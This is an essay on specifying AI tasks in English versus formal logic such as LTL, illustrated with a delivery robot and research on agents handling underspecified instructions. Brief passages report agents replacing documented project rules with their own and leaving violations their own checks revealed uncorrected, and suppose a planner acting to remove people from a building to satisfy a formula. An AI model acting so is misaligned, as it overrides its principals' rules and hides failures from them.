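# Natural language and formal languages as ways of specifying tasks for AI systems

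## What natural and formal languages are, with one task written in both

People usually give AI systems tasks in a natural language such as English. Natural languages developed among people talking to one another, and the meaning of a sentence depends partly on the situation and on what speaker and listener both know. Tasks can also be written in a formal language, in which explicit rules determine which texts are well formed and what each text means. Programming languages are the best-known formal languages. Others exist only to describe how a system should behave, such as linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Roboticists now use LTL to specify missions for robots.

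The choice matters more now that language models act on plain English. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026) argues against predictions that English will replace programming languages altogether. Engineers who want guarantees about a robot's behaviour still need formulas, which most users cannot write. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) lists users' inability to write formulas and the problem of scale as the two main bottlenecks in applying mathematical verification methods.

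### Intent, task and specification

Intent is what the person giving the task wants, whether or not they have put it into words. A specification is a text that separates acceptable outcomes or behaviours from unacceptable ones. It can be a sentence, a formula or a page of code, and it can match the intent poorly.

Wagner and colleagues describe the task itself by a space M of possible outputs and a collection of constraints, each of which is a yes-or-no test on an output. Some constraints stand in the text. Others the person simply expects, and an output that breaks one of those is still a failure. The acceptable outputs are the ones that pass every test of both kinds:

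⟦T⟧ = { y ∈ M : c(y) = 1 for every explicit or implicit constraint c }

Someone who asks for a parcel in the lab rarely adds that it should arrive unopened, so delivering a torn parcel would match the wording of the request but fail the task.

An LTL formula can only sort behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable, which is the simplest way to define a task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) also considers rankings of behaviours, which can include a second-best option. For example, a ranking can put reaching the goal safely within thirty steps first, and reaching a subgoal within twenty steps second.

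Stating a task and getting a system to carry it out are separate problems. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice has to decide what the task is and also find a signal that will make Bob pursue it. "Never open the red cabinet" is a clear instruction, but a system may still open the cabinet because its training gave it other habits or because its camera confuses red with brown. A system can also obey an incorrect specification. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who study how people misunderstand LTL, point out that a verification or planning tool applies whatever formula its user typed, even if the user misread it.

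A formal language helps people state a task, but whether the system complies depends on how it uses that statement. Schön and colleagues explain that, for some robots, engineers can compute a controller from the formula and a model of the robot, and that every run under that controller satisfies the formula as far as the model is accurate. A language model prompted with an English sentence has no such guarantee, and replacing the sentence with a formula does not provide one.

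### What makes a language formal

Wagner and colleagues define a formal language as one with deterministic rules for its syntax (which strings count as texts of the language) and its semantics (which objects each text stands for). A text therefore stands for the same thing whoever reads it. In English, the same wording can have two meanings or leave details for the listener to fill in.

A formal text often allows more than one outcome. Wagner and colleagues note that a text may stand for a whole set of objects, as long as there is no chance or guesswork in which set it is. In their example, the line of code x = 1 + 2 fixes the value that the computer stores but not where in memory the value goes. They nevertheless tend to treat formal languages as making every relevant detail explicit. That description suits a program, or the exact colour values of a pixel, better than it suits a logical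 formula, because people write formulas so that they accept many behaviours at once. The rules of the logic still determine whether any given behaviour is in the set.

In robotics, *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) calls the plain-language version of a task a mission requirement and the version in logic a mission specification. Logic is one of several ways to specify a task formally. Others include programs, tests and code contracts. A program states, step by step, what a computer should do. A test pairs one input with the result a program should produce for it, and leaves all other inputs open. A code contract states what must be true before and after a piece of a program runs.

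### The parcel task: propositions and traces

Suppose that someone in a research building tells a delivery robot:

> Take the parcel from the dock to the lab, and stay out of the corridor until the cleaners have left.

To write this in LTL one first needs a vocabulary. Its words are atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each moment. Four are enough here:

- p: the robot picks up the parcel at the dock
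- l: the robot delivers the parcel in the lab
- c: the robot is in the corridor
- g: the cleaners are gone

The dock and the lab now appear only in the definitions of p and l. That is typical, since a logic of this kind doesn't analyse the content of its atomic propositions. Something outside the formula has to decide whether a robot with one wheel over the threshold is "in the corridor". Schön and colleagues call that component the labelling function. It takes a state of the physical system and returns the list of propositions that are true in it. LTL gives an exact meaning to any formula built from these labels, but it doesn't specify how to assign them.

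A trace is the sequence of moments in one run, with the propositions that are true at each moment. If the robot picks up the parcel at moment 1 and the cleaners leave at moment 3, counting from 0, the trace begins { }, {p}, { }, {g}. Traces in standard LTL are infinite, but the robot's job ends. The usual solution is to repeat the last moment forever, as Greenman and colleagues do in the short traces they show survey participants.

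### The temporal operators

LTL adds operators about time to the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Authors write the time operators as either letters or small shapes.

| Operator | Notation | Holds at a moment if |
|---|---|---|
| next | X φ or ○φ | φ holds one moment later |
| always | G φ or □φ | φ holds now and at every later moment |
| eventually | F φ or ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later moment |
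| until | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or at some later moment, and φ holds at every moment before that one |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first moment. Greenman and colleagues define this using T ≫ k, which is the trace T without its first k moments. T satisfies φ U ψ exactly when there is some k such that T ≫ k satisfies ψ and T ≫ j satisfies φ for every j smaller than k. The other operators are defined similarly. "Next" and "until" are the only temporal operators needed, because F φ is short for "true until φ" and G φ for "not eventually not φ".

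Most of the language's range comes from nesting operators. For example, G F c requires the robot to be in the corridor infinitely often, since at every moment there must be a corridor visit still to come. F G c requires it to enter the corridor at some point and never leave.

In mathematics, the set of traces that satisfy a formula is called the formula's language. Two formulas with the same language have the same meaning, even if they look different. Schön and colleagues count a translation as correct when the machine's formula has the same language as the formula the user intended.

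### From the sentence to the formula

The first half of the instruction becomes F(p ∧ F l), which is easiest to read from the inside out. F l holds at any moment when a delivery is happening or still to come. p ∧ F l holds at any such moment when the robot also picks up the parcel. The outer F requires p ∧ F l to hold at some moment in the run. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) uses a formula of the same shape for a taxi that must fetch a passenger and then drop the passenger off.

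Formulas of this shape have a known problem. Menghi and colleagues discuss a robot that must visit a kitchen and then an office, and show that F(kitchen ∧ F office) also accepts a run in which the robot visits the office first, then the kitchen, then the office again. If the early visit matters, the author has to add the clause (¬office) U kitchen to forbid it. For one parcel the problem is mostly harmless, because a robot cannot deliver what it has not yet collected. But this depends on p and l being true only at the moments of pick-up and delivery. If the labelling function instead kept each label true forever after its event, F(p ∧ F l) would hold whenever both events occurred, in either order, and the same formula would no longer express "then".

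The other half, "stay out of the corridor until the cleaners have left", becomes ¬c U g. Littman and colleagues give the same pattern for avoiding a bad state on the way to a goal. The word "and" in the sentence becomes ∧, and the whole task reads:

F(p ∧ F l) ∧ (¬c U g)

The formula allows the robot to deliver today or next month, by any route. The robot may enter the corridor at the moment the cleaners leave, because "until" restricts only the moments before that one. If the cleaners go to lunch and come back, the robot may drive among them, since ¬c U g restricts nothing after g first becomes true. Whoever gave the English instruction may well object to that last run, and would then need a different formula, such as G(c → g), which allows the robot in the corridor only when the cleaners are gone. ¬c U g is no closer to the intent than the English sentence was, but one can check whether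 it accepts a given run.

### Three runs, and two kinds of "until"

In the table below, the "cleaners leave" run goes as the speaker presumably imagined. In the "detour" run, the cleaners never leave, and the robot carries the parcel round the outside of the building.

| Moment | Cleaners leave | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | { } | { } |
| 1 | {p} | {p} |
| 2 | { } | { } |
| 3 | {g} | { } |
| 4 | {c, g} | { } |
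| 5 | {l, g} | {l} |
| 6 and ever after | {g} | { } |

In the run "cleaners leave", the robot picks up the parcel at moment 1 and a delivery follows at moment 5, so F(p ∧ F l) holds. The second half, ¬c U g, requires a moment at which g is true, with c false at every earlier moment. It holds too, because g is first true at moment 3 and c is false at moments 0, 1 and 2. The run therefore satisfies the whole formula.

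In "detour", the delivery half of the formula holds as before. The clause ¬c U g fails because "until" requires a moment at which g is true, and there is none. The whole formula is therefore false for this run, even though the robot delivered the parcel and never entered the corridor.

The culprit is the operator. The U of LTL is a strong until: it requires the awaited event to happen. Logicians also use a weak until, written W, which drops that requirement. With it the corridor clause becomes

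(¬c U g) ∨ G¬c

so that either the robot stays out until the cleaners leave, or it stays out for ever. "Detour" satisfies G¬c and passes. Strong until is just weak until plus a promise: ¬c U g means the same as (¬c W g) ∧ F g, and F g is the statement that the cleaners do leave at some point.

The wording of the English sentence doesn't settle whether it contains that promise. Most speakers would assume that the cleaners will leave, but that is different from making their departure part of the robot's job. There is also a third candidate. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a web page of ready-made formulas, translates "P is false before R" as F R → (¬P U R). For the corridor this gives F g → (¬c U g), which lets the robot do anything if the cleaners never leave. A new run, "shortcut", illustrates the difference. It is identical to "detour" except that at moment 4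 the robot drives through the corridor, past the cleaners.

| Corridor clause | Cleaners leave | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong until: ¬c U g | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| weak until: (¬c U g) ∨ G¬c | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| conditional: F g → (¬c U g) | accepts | accepts | accepts |

For wet floors and cleaners, the weak version is almost certainly the right one. The conditional version doesn't work as an instruction, because a robot in the corridor at moment 4 has broken the rule only if the cleaners leave later, and it can't know whether they will. (The conditional makes more sense for "no music before the guests arrive".) The strong version has a subtler problem, which is that the robot's success depends on other people. A planner that maximizes the chance of satisfying it can raise that chance by doing anything that gets the cleaners out of the building.

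The published catalogues use different operators. Specification Patterns gives "S precedes P" as ¬P W S, with the weak until. Menghi and colleagues, who drew 22 mission patterns from 245 requirements in the robotics literature, use the strong until for a pattern they call past avoidance. Their English example is that if the robot enters location 1, it should not have visited location 2 before. A robot that never enters location 1 satisfies that sentence but not the formula. Schön and colleagues also translate "stay out until" with the strong operator, and they note in their table of patterns that the earlier catalogue has the weak one. In their test with a mine rover, however, the wait ends when the rover itself reaches another place, so strong until is reasonable because it requires something the rover can bring about.

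### From a stated task to an agent that learns it

A formula separates good runs from bad ones. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, also needs a model of its situation and a signal to learn from.

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the parcel robot, a state might record where the robot is, whether it is carrying the parcel and whether the cleaners are still around. The actions might be driving to an adjoining room, lifting, setting down and waiting. Waiting at the corridor door might lead, with probability 0.1, to a state in which the cleaners are gone. If each step carries its labels, every run through an MDP produces a trace that one can check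 a formula against.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. One policy for the parcel robot waits at the door while the cleaners are around, and another drives straight through. Because chance affects what happens, a single policy can produce many traces, only some of which satisfy the formula. When the task is an LTL formula, Littman and colleagues therefore aim for the policy most likely to satisfy it.

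More commonly, the signal is a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number at each step. In the standard version, the number may depend on the current state, the action and the state that follows, but not on the earlier history. A designer could give the robot 1 point for the delivery and subtract points for driving among the cleaners. Abel and colleagues see such numbers as part of Alice's second problem, which is getting Bob to pursue a task she already has in mind. They prove that for some combinations of task and environment, no standard reward function captures the task.

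Discounting makes later rewards count for less. The agent learns to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point at step 5 is worth 0.59 at the start, and a point at step 20 only 0.12. Suppose the robot can deliver at step 5 by driving past the cleaners at step 4, or at step 20 by waiting for them to go. The shortcut gains it 0.47. Since the penalty at step 4 is also discounted, it has to exceed 0.71 points to make waiting the better choice. If the cleaners are slower and waiting delays the delivery until step 40, the penalty has to exceed 0.88. The required penalty therefore depends on the waiting time, even though the task and the formula ¬c U g stay the same. Littman and colleagues consider this the main weakness of rewards as a way of specifying tasks. A penalty of 0.9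 covers every possible waiting time in the parcel example, but they construct a small environment in which no penalty, however large, produces the behaviour the designer wanted.

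## What plain-language instructions leave open

Turning the parcel instruction into a formula meant deciding things that the English sentence had left to the listener, such as whether the cleaners' departure is part of the job. Instructions can leave things open in several ways. An ambiguous word needs replacing with a clearer one, a vague word needs a threshold, and a missing detail needs another sentence.

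### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing detail

A phrase is ambiguous if it has two or more meanings. The ambiguity is lexical if it comes from a single word. Someone who tells an office agent to "update the client" may want it to write to a customer or to install a new version of a program. Freestone's *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, which advises the Australian Army on language models, borrows a newspaper headline from the psychologist Steven Pinker as an example: "Iraqi Head Seeks Arms".

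In structural ambiguity, every word is clear, but the words can be grouped in more than one way. "Delete the logs and backups older than thirty days" may cover all the logs or only the old ones, and an agent that wrongly picks the first reading deletes this morning's logs. Scope ambiguity is the special case in which it is unclear how much of the sentence a word like "not" or "every" applies to. For example, "Do not wait in the corridor until the cleaners have left" can mean that the robot must not wait there at all before they leave, or that it must not wait there the whole time, though a short stop is fine. With w for "the robot is waiting in the corridor", g for "the cleaners are gone" and U for "until", the two meanings are (¬w) U g and ¬(w U g). If the robot waits at moment 0 and then drives off, and the cleaners leave at moment 3, it violates the first formula and satisfies the second.

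A reference is unclear when the listener cannot tell what a phrase refers to. In "copy the settings file to the server and restart it", "it" could mean the server or the program that uses the file. Freestone separates two sources of the problem. In co-reference, a word such as "she" depends on something earlier in the conversation. In deixis, words such as "here", "that" and "now" depend on the speaker's situation. An agent that works through a queue of messages overnight can easily mistake which day "today's report" refers to.

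A vague word has one meaning but no sharp boundary. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, give the example of a database question about "quick pit stops" with no time limit. Readers know what "quick" means but can't tell from the question whether 25 seconds counts. Resolving the vagueness means setting a cutoff rather than choosing among several meanings.

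An instruction is underspecified when its wording is clear but leaves out a detail. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who writes a long prompt for a travel adviser and never mentions visas. A user then asks for a week in China in July. This omission differs from ambiguity because the prompt has no second meaning that covers visas.

Researchers draw these distinctions differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Trinh and colleagues class the pit stops as missing information. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts vague wording as ambiguity and reserves "underspecificity" for absent information. Some cases are hard to classify under any scheme. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) discusses a programming exercise that asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole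 numbers, decimals and text. The paper calls the exercise ambiguous, but one could equally say that the exercise is missing information about which types of value count.

### The readings of the parcel sentence

All five problems occur in the instruction "Take the parcel from the dock to the lab, and stay out of the corridor until the cleaners have left."

| Words | Problem | Readings or open details |
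|---|---|---|
| the dock | lexical ambiguity | the loading dock; the robot's charging dock |
| take the parcel from the dock | structure | collect the parcel at the dock; find the parcel that came in at the dock, wherever it is now |
| the cleaners | reference | the people in the corridor; everyone on the cleaning shift |
| have left | reference | have left the corridor; have left the building |
| out of the corridor | vagueness | a doorway may or may not count |
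| (no words) | underspecification | the route, the deadline, who receives the parcel, what to do if the lab is locked |

The first four rows are two-way choices, and the grammar allows every combination, so the sentence has sixteen readings even before we consider where the corridor ends or when the task is due. A person standing in the building would probably not notice the ambiguity.

The LTL formula left most of these readings open because its propositions are defined in English. For example, "The cleaners are gone" still leaves unclear where they have gone from.

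### The ladder of specification

Only some gaps in an instruction matter. Wagner and colleagues sort instructions by how much of what the speaker wants appears in the words, and call the result the ladder of specification.

Instructions range from overspecified to underspecified. Overspecification gives more detail than the listener strictly needs, as in "a cat, not a dog", to guard against misunderstanding. Full specification includes every relevant detail. Pragmatic underspecification leaves out details that the speaker expects the listener to infer. At the far end of the range, indifferent underspecification leaves out details that the speaker doesn't mind about.

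Pragmatic underspecification covers three situations. The speaker may have a clear intention and rely on shared knowledge, as when a client who asks for "professional styling" assumes the usual principles of design. The speaker may have latent preferences, which they notice only when a result annoys them. Or the speaker may delegate, as when a manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" has no view about the details and trusts the engineer's judgement, but would still object to some choices. Whoever sent the robot probably had a clear intention about which lab it should go to, delegated the route, and had a latent preference about where to put parcels that they will notice only when one is in their way.

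Of the two kinds of underspecification, only the pragmatic kind can make an output unacceptable, because a task is defined as a set of explicit and implicit constraints. Suppose the robot can leave the parcel on the bench or on the floor. If the speaker doesn't mind which, both outcomes satisfy the constraints and are acceptable. If the speaker expects the bench, that expectation is an implicit constraint, and the robot can break it while still following the instruction literally.

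An instruction can be worded the same way whether the speaker is indifferent or has an unstated preference. "Take it to the lab" doesn't reveal whether the speaker cares about the bench, and if the preference is latent, the speaker doesn't know either. Even Wagner and colleagues' example of indifference, "use any reasonable color scheme", expresses a preference, since "reasonable" presumably excludes yellow text on a white page.

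The definition also misses failures of consistency. Yang and colleagues point out that developers who have no view on some behaviour may still expect a model to do the same thing each time, because their users learn what to expect. A constraint in Wagner and colleagues' framework tests only one output, so it cannot express that expectation.

### Why speakers leave things out

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how listeners fill gaps. Listeners assume that the speaker is cooperating, which includes being relevant and giving as much information as the purpose requires, but no more. When the literal meaning of a remark would not be cooperative, they look for a further meaning that would be. Suppose a dispatcher asks whether the robot can go to the lab, and a colleague replies, "The cleaners are in the corridor." The reply doesn't literally answer the question,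 but the dispatcher assumes that it is relevant and concludes that the robot should wait or go round.

Grice also observed that a speaker can cancel such an inference without self-contradiction, as in "The cleaners are in the corridor, but go ahead." This gives a rough test for choosing between the two kinds of "until". The order "Stay out until the cleaners have left, and if they never leave, stay out" is consistent, which suggests that listeners infer the cleaners' departure and that it isn't part of the meaning of "until". This is a further reason to prefer the weak operator here.

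Leaving things out of an instruction saves effort. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and colleagues argued in 2012 that an efficient language should be ambiguous wherever context helps to settle the meaning. Without context, the words have to supply H(M) bits of information, where M is what the speaker means and H measures the listener's uncertainty. With context C, they need to supply only H(M|C), the uncertainty that remains once the listener knows C, and on average this is never larger. If a parcel could be meant for any of eight equally likely labs, picking one out takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the address label narrows the choice to two labs, one bit is enough, and if it leaves only one, the speaker can just say "the lab". If speakers always had to name the lab, they would repeat what the listener can already see on the label. Ambiguity also lets people reuse short, easy words for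 several meanings. Following this work, Wagner and colleagues describe ambiguity as a form of compression.

A speaker can leave details out only if the listener has the same context. In the parcel example, the listener must see the label and know that nobody leaves deliveries at a charging dock. Wagner and colleagues add that the listener must understand this particular speaker's knowledge and preferences. When the context doesn't resolve an ambiguity, the listener has to notice and ask. An agent that receives only the text of a message has very little of this context, so a short sentence that worked between colleagues may be incomplete for the agent.

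Freestone draws a stronger conclusion, that natural language is the wrong medium for commanding machines when the stakes are high. It evolved among people who partly cooperated and partly competed, and most conversation serves purposes such as gossip and entertainment rather than direct command. Armies train people to give orders in standard vocabulary and fixed formats, and to read them back. This practice is good evidence that ordinary English is risky even between people with similar training. The evolutionary argument is weaker, because a language's origin doesn't determine how well a given listener handles it, which for language models has to be tested by experiment.

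### How often models guess the missing requirement

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later turned out to be necessary. The agent could have inferred from the project itself about half (52%) of the useful requirements that users added later.

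Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of these, and automatic checkers tested the outputs against all 20. The checkers agreed with human judges 95.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues counted an unstated requirement as met if at least 98% of outputs satisfied it. By that standard, the three models met 41.1% of the unstated requirements. They met 70.7% of those about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% of those that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather.

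Not all of the remaining 58.9% are failures, because the 98% bar is high and a requirement stayed on the list even if only one of three annotators thought it important. The instability of the guesses is more worrying. Success on a requirement varied more than twice as much across prompts that left it out as across prompts that stated it. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, performance also dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, for instance, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A developer who had relied on that default would have had no reason to test for it.

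Stating every requirement is only a partial remedy. When a prompt contained a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also dropped others for no obvious reason. Yang and colleagues used a program to search for the requirements worth stating, which raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

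Running an unclear instruction several times and comparing the answers often fails to reveal that it is unclear, as Richter and Papadakis show. They took 378 short Python exercises in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and had three models write ten programs for each. For between 50% and 73% of the altered exercises, depending on the model and the kind of alteration, all ten programs behaved identically on the test inputs. In 23% to 55% of cases, the ten programs agreed and were all wrong, compared with 10% to 11% for the original exercises. In the exercise about the maximum value, the models' programs kept returning the largest number of any type, while the exercise's tests required the largest whole number.

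An answer counted as wrong if it failed the original exercise's tests, but nobody could reliably recover that exercise from a contradictory description. The study is therefore a harsh test of the model's guesses. It is better evidence about whether users can detect guessing, because ten matching answers gave them no sign that the model had guessed.

### Whether agents ask, and how much it helps

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether models can tell when they need to ask questions. They took 500 real reports of software faults and had a language model shorten each one, leaving out most of the technical detail. An agent received either the full or the short version and could put questions to a simulated user who had the full one. Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the short reports when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear. When told that questions were critical to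 success, it asked questions on 82% of the short reports and only 3% of the full ones. No other model did as well. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the prompt, and Llama 3.1 70B, under the strongest encouragement, asked questions on more than 90% of both kinds.

Real gaps are less obvious than that, since many come to light only once work has started. Trinh and colleagues built 300 database and software tasks, each with three to five pieces of information missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could question a simulated colleague at any time, but got an answer only if its question addressed one of the gaps. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions addressed 61% of the gaps, compared with 11% when it had just the task description and no access to the database. On the software tasks, its questions addressed 35% of the gaps, and GPT-5.3-Codex's addressed 24%.

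The next table compares percentage success rates from three studies. Each study tested a model with unclear instructions and no chance to ask questions, with unclear instructions and a chance to ask, and with complete information.

| Study and task | Model | No questions | With questions | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wang and colleagues: freelance software projects | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
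| Li, Wang and colleagues: the same projects | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |
| Richter and Papadakis: ambiguous exercises | GPT-4.1-mini | 36 | 51 | 76 |
| Richter and Papadakis: contradictory exercises | GPT-4.1-mini | 11 | 14 | 76 |
| Trinh and colleagues: database queries | Claude Opus 4.6 | at most 5 | 39 | 91 |
| Trinh and colleagues: software changes | Claude Opus 4.6 | at most 5 | 9 | 69 |

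The gains differ partly because the studies differed in how the decision to ask was made. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told their agents to clarify the requirements. They adapted 100 projects from jobs worth at least $4,000 each on the freelance site Upwork, and the agent questioned a simulated client before writing any code. In Richter and Papadakis's simulation, a question came up only when the model's own programs disagreed, so 23% of the ambiguous exercises ended in a wrong program and no question. Trinh and colleagues let the agent decide whether to ask. They also kept only tasks that models could hardly ever pass without asking, and counted a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. Their rows therefore show how agents handle gaps they can't fill by guessing, not how often such gaps occur.

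When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions, success rose by up to 74% relative to working from the short report alone, and the models reached 54% to 89% of the performance they had with the full report. Asking more questions did not reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, with similar results, because Claude first looked through the code and then asked about what it couldn't find there.

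All these gains probably overstate how well the method works. The simulated users had the complete requirements and never lost patience, and in Li and colleagues' study a second model checked the client's replies before the agent saw them. Even so, in a separate quiz, agents misstated 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained to them.

A user can also be unaware of a requirement. In Liu and colleagues' main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that payments that timed out had usually gone through, and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows this instruction will charge customers twice. The owner wants one charge per order and would say so if asked, but only someone who had read the logs would think to ask.

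Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, in software and in research, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's code, records or behaviour. The opening instruction covered at most two of them. Eight leading models met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks when given the full list, but in 3% to 28% at the first attempt when given the partial instruction, even though they could question the user. The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the drop, but the average share of requirements met also fell, by 23 to 43 percentage points. After a failed attempt, the simulated user reported a consequence, such as a double charge. The models fixed 37% to 59% of the reported problems by their next attempt, but at most 18% of those not yet reported.

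Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs, including some by weaker models, and found that most of the failures did not result from a lack of information. In 25 runs, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In another 21, it had run a check that showed the violation but never corrected it.

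## Dijkstra's case against programming in natural language, and the replies

People argued about giving computers instructions in English long before any computer could follow them. The best-known attack on the idea is a short note that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1979. People still quote it in arguments about language models, though several of its premises have held up better than its conclusion.

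### COBOL and the proposals of 1966

COBOL, a language for business programs, dates from April 1960 and reads a little like English. Where a more mathematical language has `pay = hours * rate`, a COBOL programmer can write `MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY`. HOPL's *COBOL*, an entry in an online history of programming languages, says the style was meant to make programs largely self-documenting. The designers replaced only a few symbols, mostly arithmetic ones, with English words, because other languages of the period already used English for the rest. COBOL is still a formal language, and a compiler rejects "work out the pay from the hours and the rate".

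Jean Sammet, one of COBOL's designers, made "a personal plea" in *The use of English as a programming language* (1966) for programming in English or any other natural language. Halpern (1966) argued for the same position in *Foundations of the case for natural-language programming*, at a computing conference that November.

I. D. Hill argued in the 1972 article *Wouldn't It Be Nice If We Could Write Computer Programs in Ordinary English – Or Would It?* that ordinary English is too ambiguous for exact instructions. A clever enough machine could overcome that problem by asking which meaning the user intended. Dijkstra's case is harder to answer because most of it would hold even if English had no ambiguous sentences.

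### Whether English saves the user work

Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, starts from an old complaint that computers carry out a program exactly as written, even when a moment's thought would reveal an obvious mistake. Some people hoped to fix this with machines that accept instructions in the user's native language. Such machines would be much more complicated, but they would make the user's life easier by taking over part of the work.

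Dijkstra argues that giving the machine more of the work does not necessarily leave the user with less. The case for programming in natural language assumes that the total amount of work is fixed. But communicating across an interface is also work, and changing the interface can increase the work on both sides. He says "sobering experience" had taught programmers this, and led them to prefer narrow interfaces, where little passes between the two sides.

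The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that using English might not save work. Whether it does depends on what the user would do otherwise. Someone who can't program and wants a payroll report already has to explain it in English to a programmer and answer the programmer's questions. Explaining it to a machine instead adds no work. The premise has more force for a fluent programmer, who would be giving up a language that already suits the job.

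Miller (1981), in *Natural language programming*, studied how people without programming experience write procedures in English. Miller, who worked at IBM, paid 14 students to imagine they were clerks with three files on a company's employees, and to type instructions that a new clerk could follow. Two files were sorted by name and the third by employee number, so a clerk who had only a name needed to find the number in the second file before using the third. Every student wrote instructions for the same six requests, which took about four hours on average, including training. The table gives the average length of the instructions and the total number of necessary actions that the 14 students left out.

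| Request | Average words | Actions left out |
|---|---|---|
| List the photographers with a "superior" rating | 68 | 1 |
| List everyone over 50 who earns more than $8 an hour | 83 | 1 |
| List everyone aged 64 or more with at least 20 years' experience | 95 | 13 |
| List technicians on $6 an hour or more, and unmarried people on less | 145 | 54 |
| List the wages due for the last pay period | 94 | 17 |
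| Enter a new employee in the files | 137 | 16 |

The fourth request required all three files, and the steps students most often forgot included those for getting from one file to another. In the wages request, they often forgot to look up the hourly pay or multiply it by the hours. Of the references to data, 42% made sense only with information from outside the step they appeared in. Nobody wrote a full "if … then … else". Students typically told the clerk to write down a person's name if the person was over 50, without saying what to do for anyone younger.

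Miller showed a fragment like that to about two dozen people who had never learned programming. Almost all of them knew that when they came to a younger employee, they should go on to the next one. When asked whether the text implied this, they typically replied that people always do that in such a situation.

Miller concluded that an unrestricted English interface was years away, and doubted that it would turn everyone into a programmer. The results are weaker evidence against English than those conclusions suggest. Many of the omissions matter only to a listener without common sense. The study also had no group writing in a programming language, so it can't show that the students would have left out less in one. Miller accepted that the students' planning, rather than their English, may have been the problem, since they began typing soon after seeing each problem and hardly revised anything.

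So a listener that knows how wages work does save the user from spelling out at least the routine details. But the user still has to supply the details that no listener could infer, and this involves the extra work that Dijkstra predicted.

### What symbols did for mathematics

Dijkstra next argues from history that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial. Algebra in the Islamic world, he writes, died when it went back to words after a timid attempt at symbols. In his view, the modern civilised world could emerge only because of the formal notations of Viète, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole, which let schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

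A problem from the ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi illustrates the last claim. He asks for a number whose square, together with ten times the number, makes 39. His method, in words, is to halve the ten, multiply the half by itself, add the result to 39, take the square root and subtract the half. In modern notation:

x² + 10x = 39

(x + 5)² = 64

x = 3

Each line follows from the one before by a rule that a pupil can apply mechanically, and the same steps work with any other numbers in place of 10 and 39. (The steps also give −13, which al-Khwarizmi did not count as a solution.) The verbal recipe gives the right answer, but a reader would find it much harder to see why the method works or how to change it.

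Dijkstra's history is too neat, because European mathematicians had gone well beyond the Greeks before they had the notation he credits for their progress. Gerolamo Cardano published the solution of the cubic equation in 1545, largely in words, more than forty years before Viète's symbolic algebra. The more serious objection is that symbols make calculating easier, but not everyone has to calculate. Al-Khwarizmi's pupil does, while a customer who wants to know the width of a field only has to say so and can leave the algebra to someone else.

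Dijkstra's premise therefore gives good reason to have a formal text wherever someone must derive consequences from a specification, for example to prove that a robot's controller can never violate it. But it gives little reason to make the person who wants the task done write that text. Even mathematicians state and prove most theorems in prose mixed with symbols.

### Which mistakes formal rules catch

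Dijkstra also argues that people who manipulate formal texts need to obey only a few simple rules, and that these rules exclude all sorts of nonsense. To him, the "naturalness" of native languages means that they make it easy to make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

Contradictions can be easier to find in temporal logic than in English. Suppose page 2 of a robot's instructions requires it to inspect the corridor at some point, and page 40 forbids it ever to go in. Someone who reads all forty pages may well miss the conflict. In linear temporal logic, with c for "the robot is in the corridor", the two rules are F c and G ¬c, and a program can prove that no trace satisfies both.

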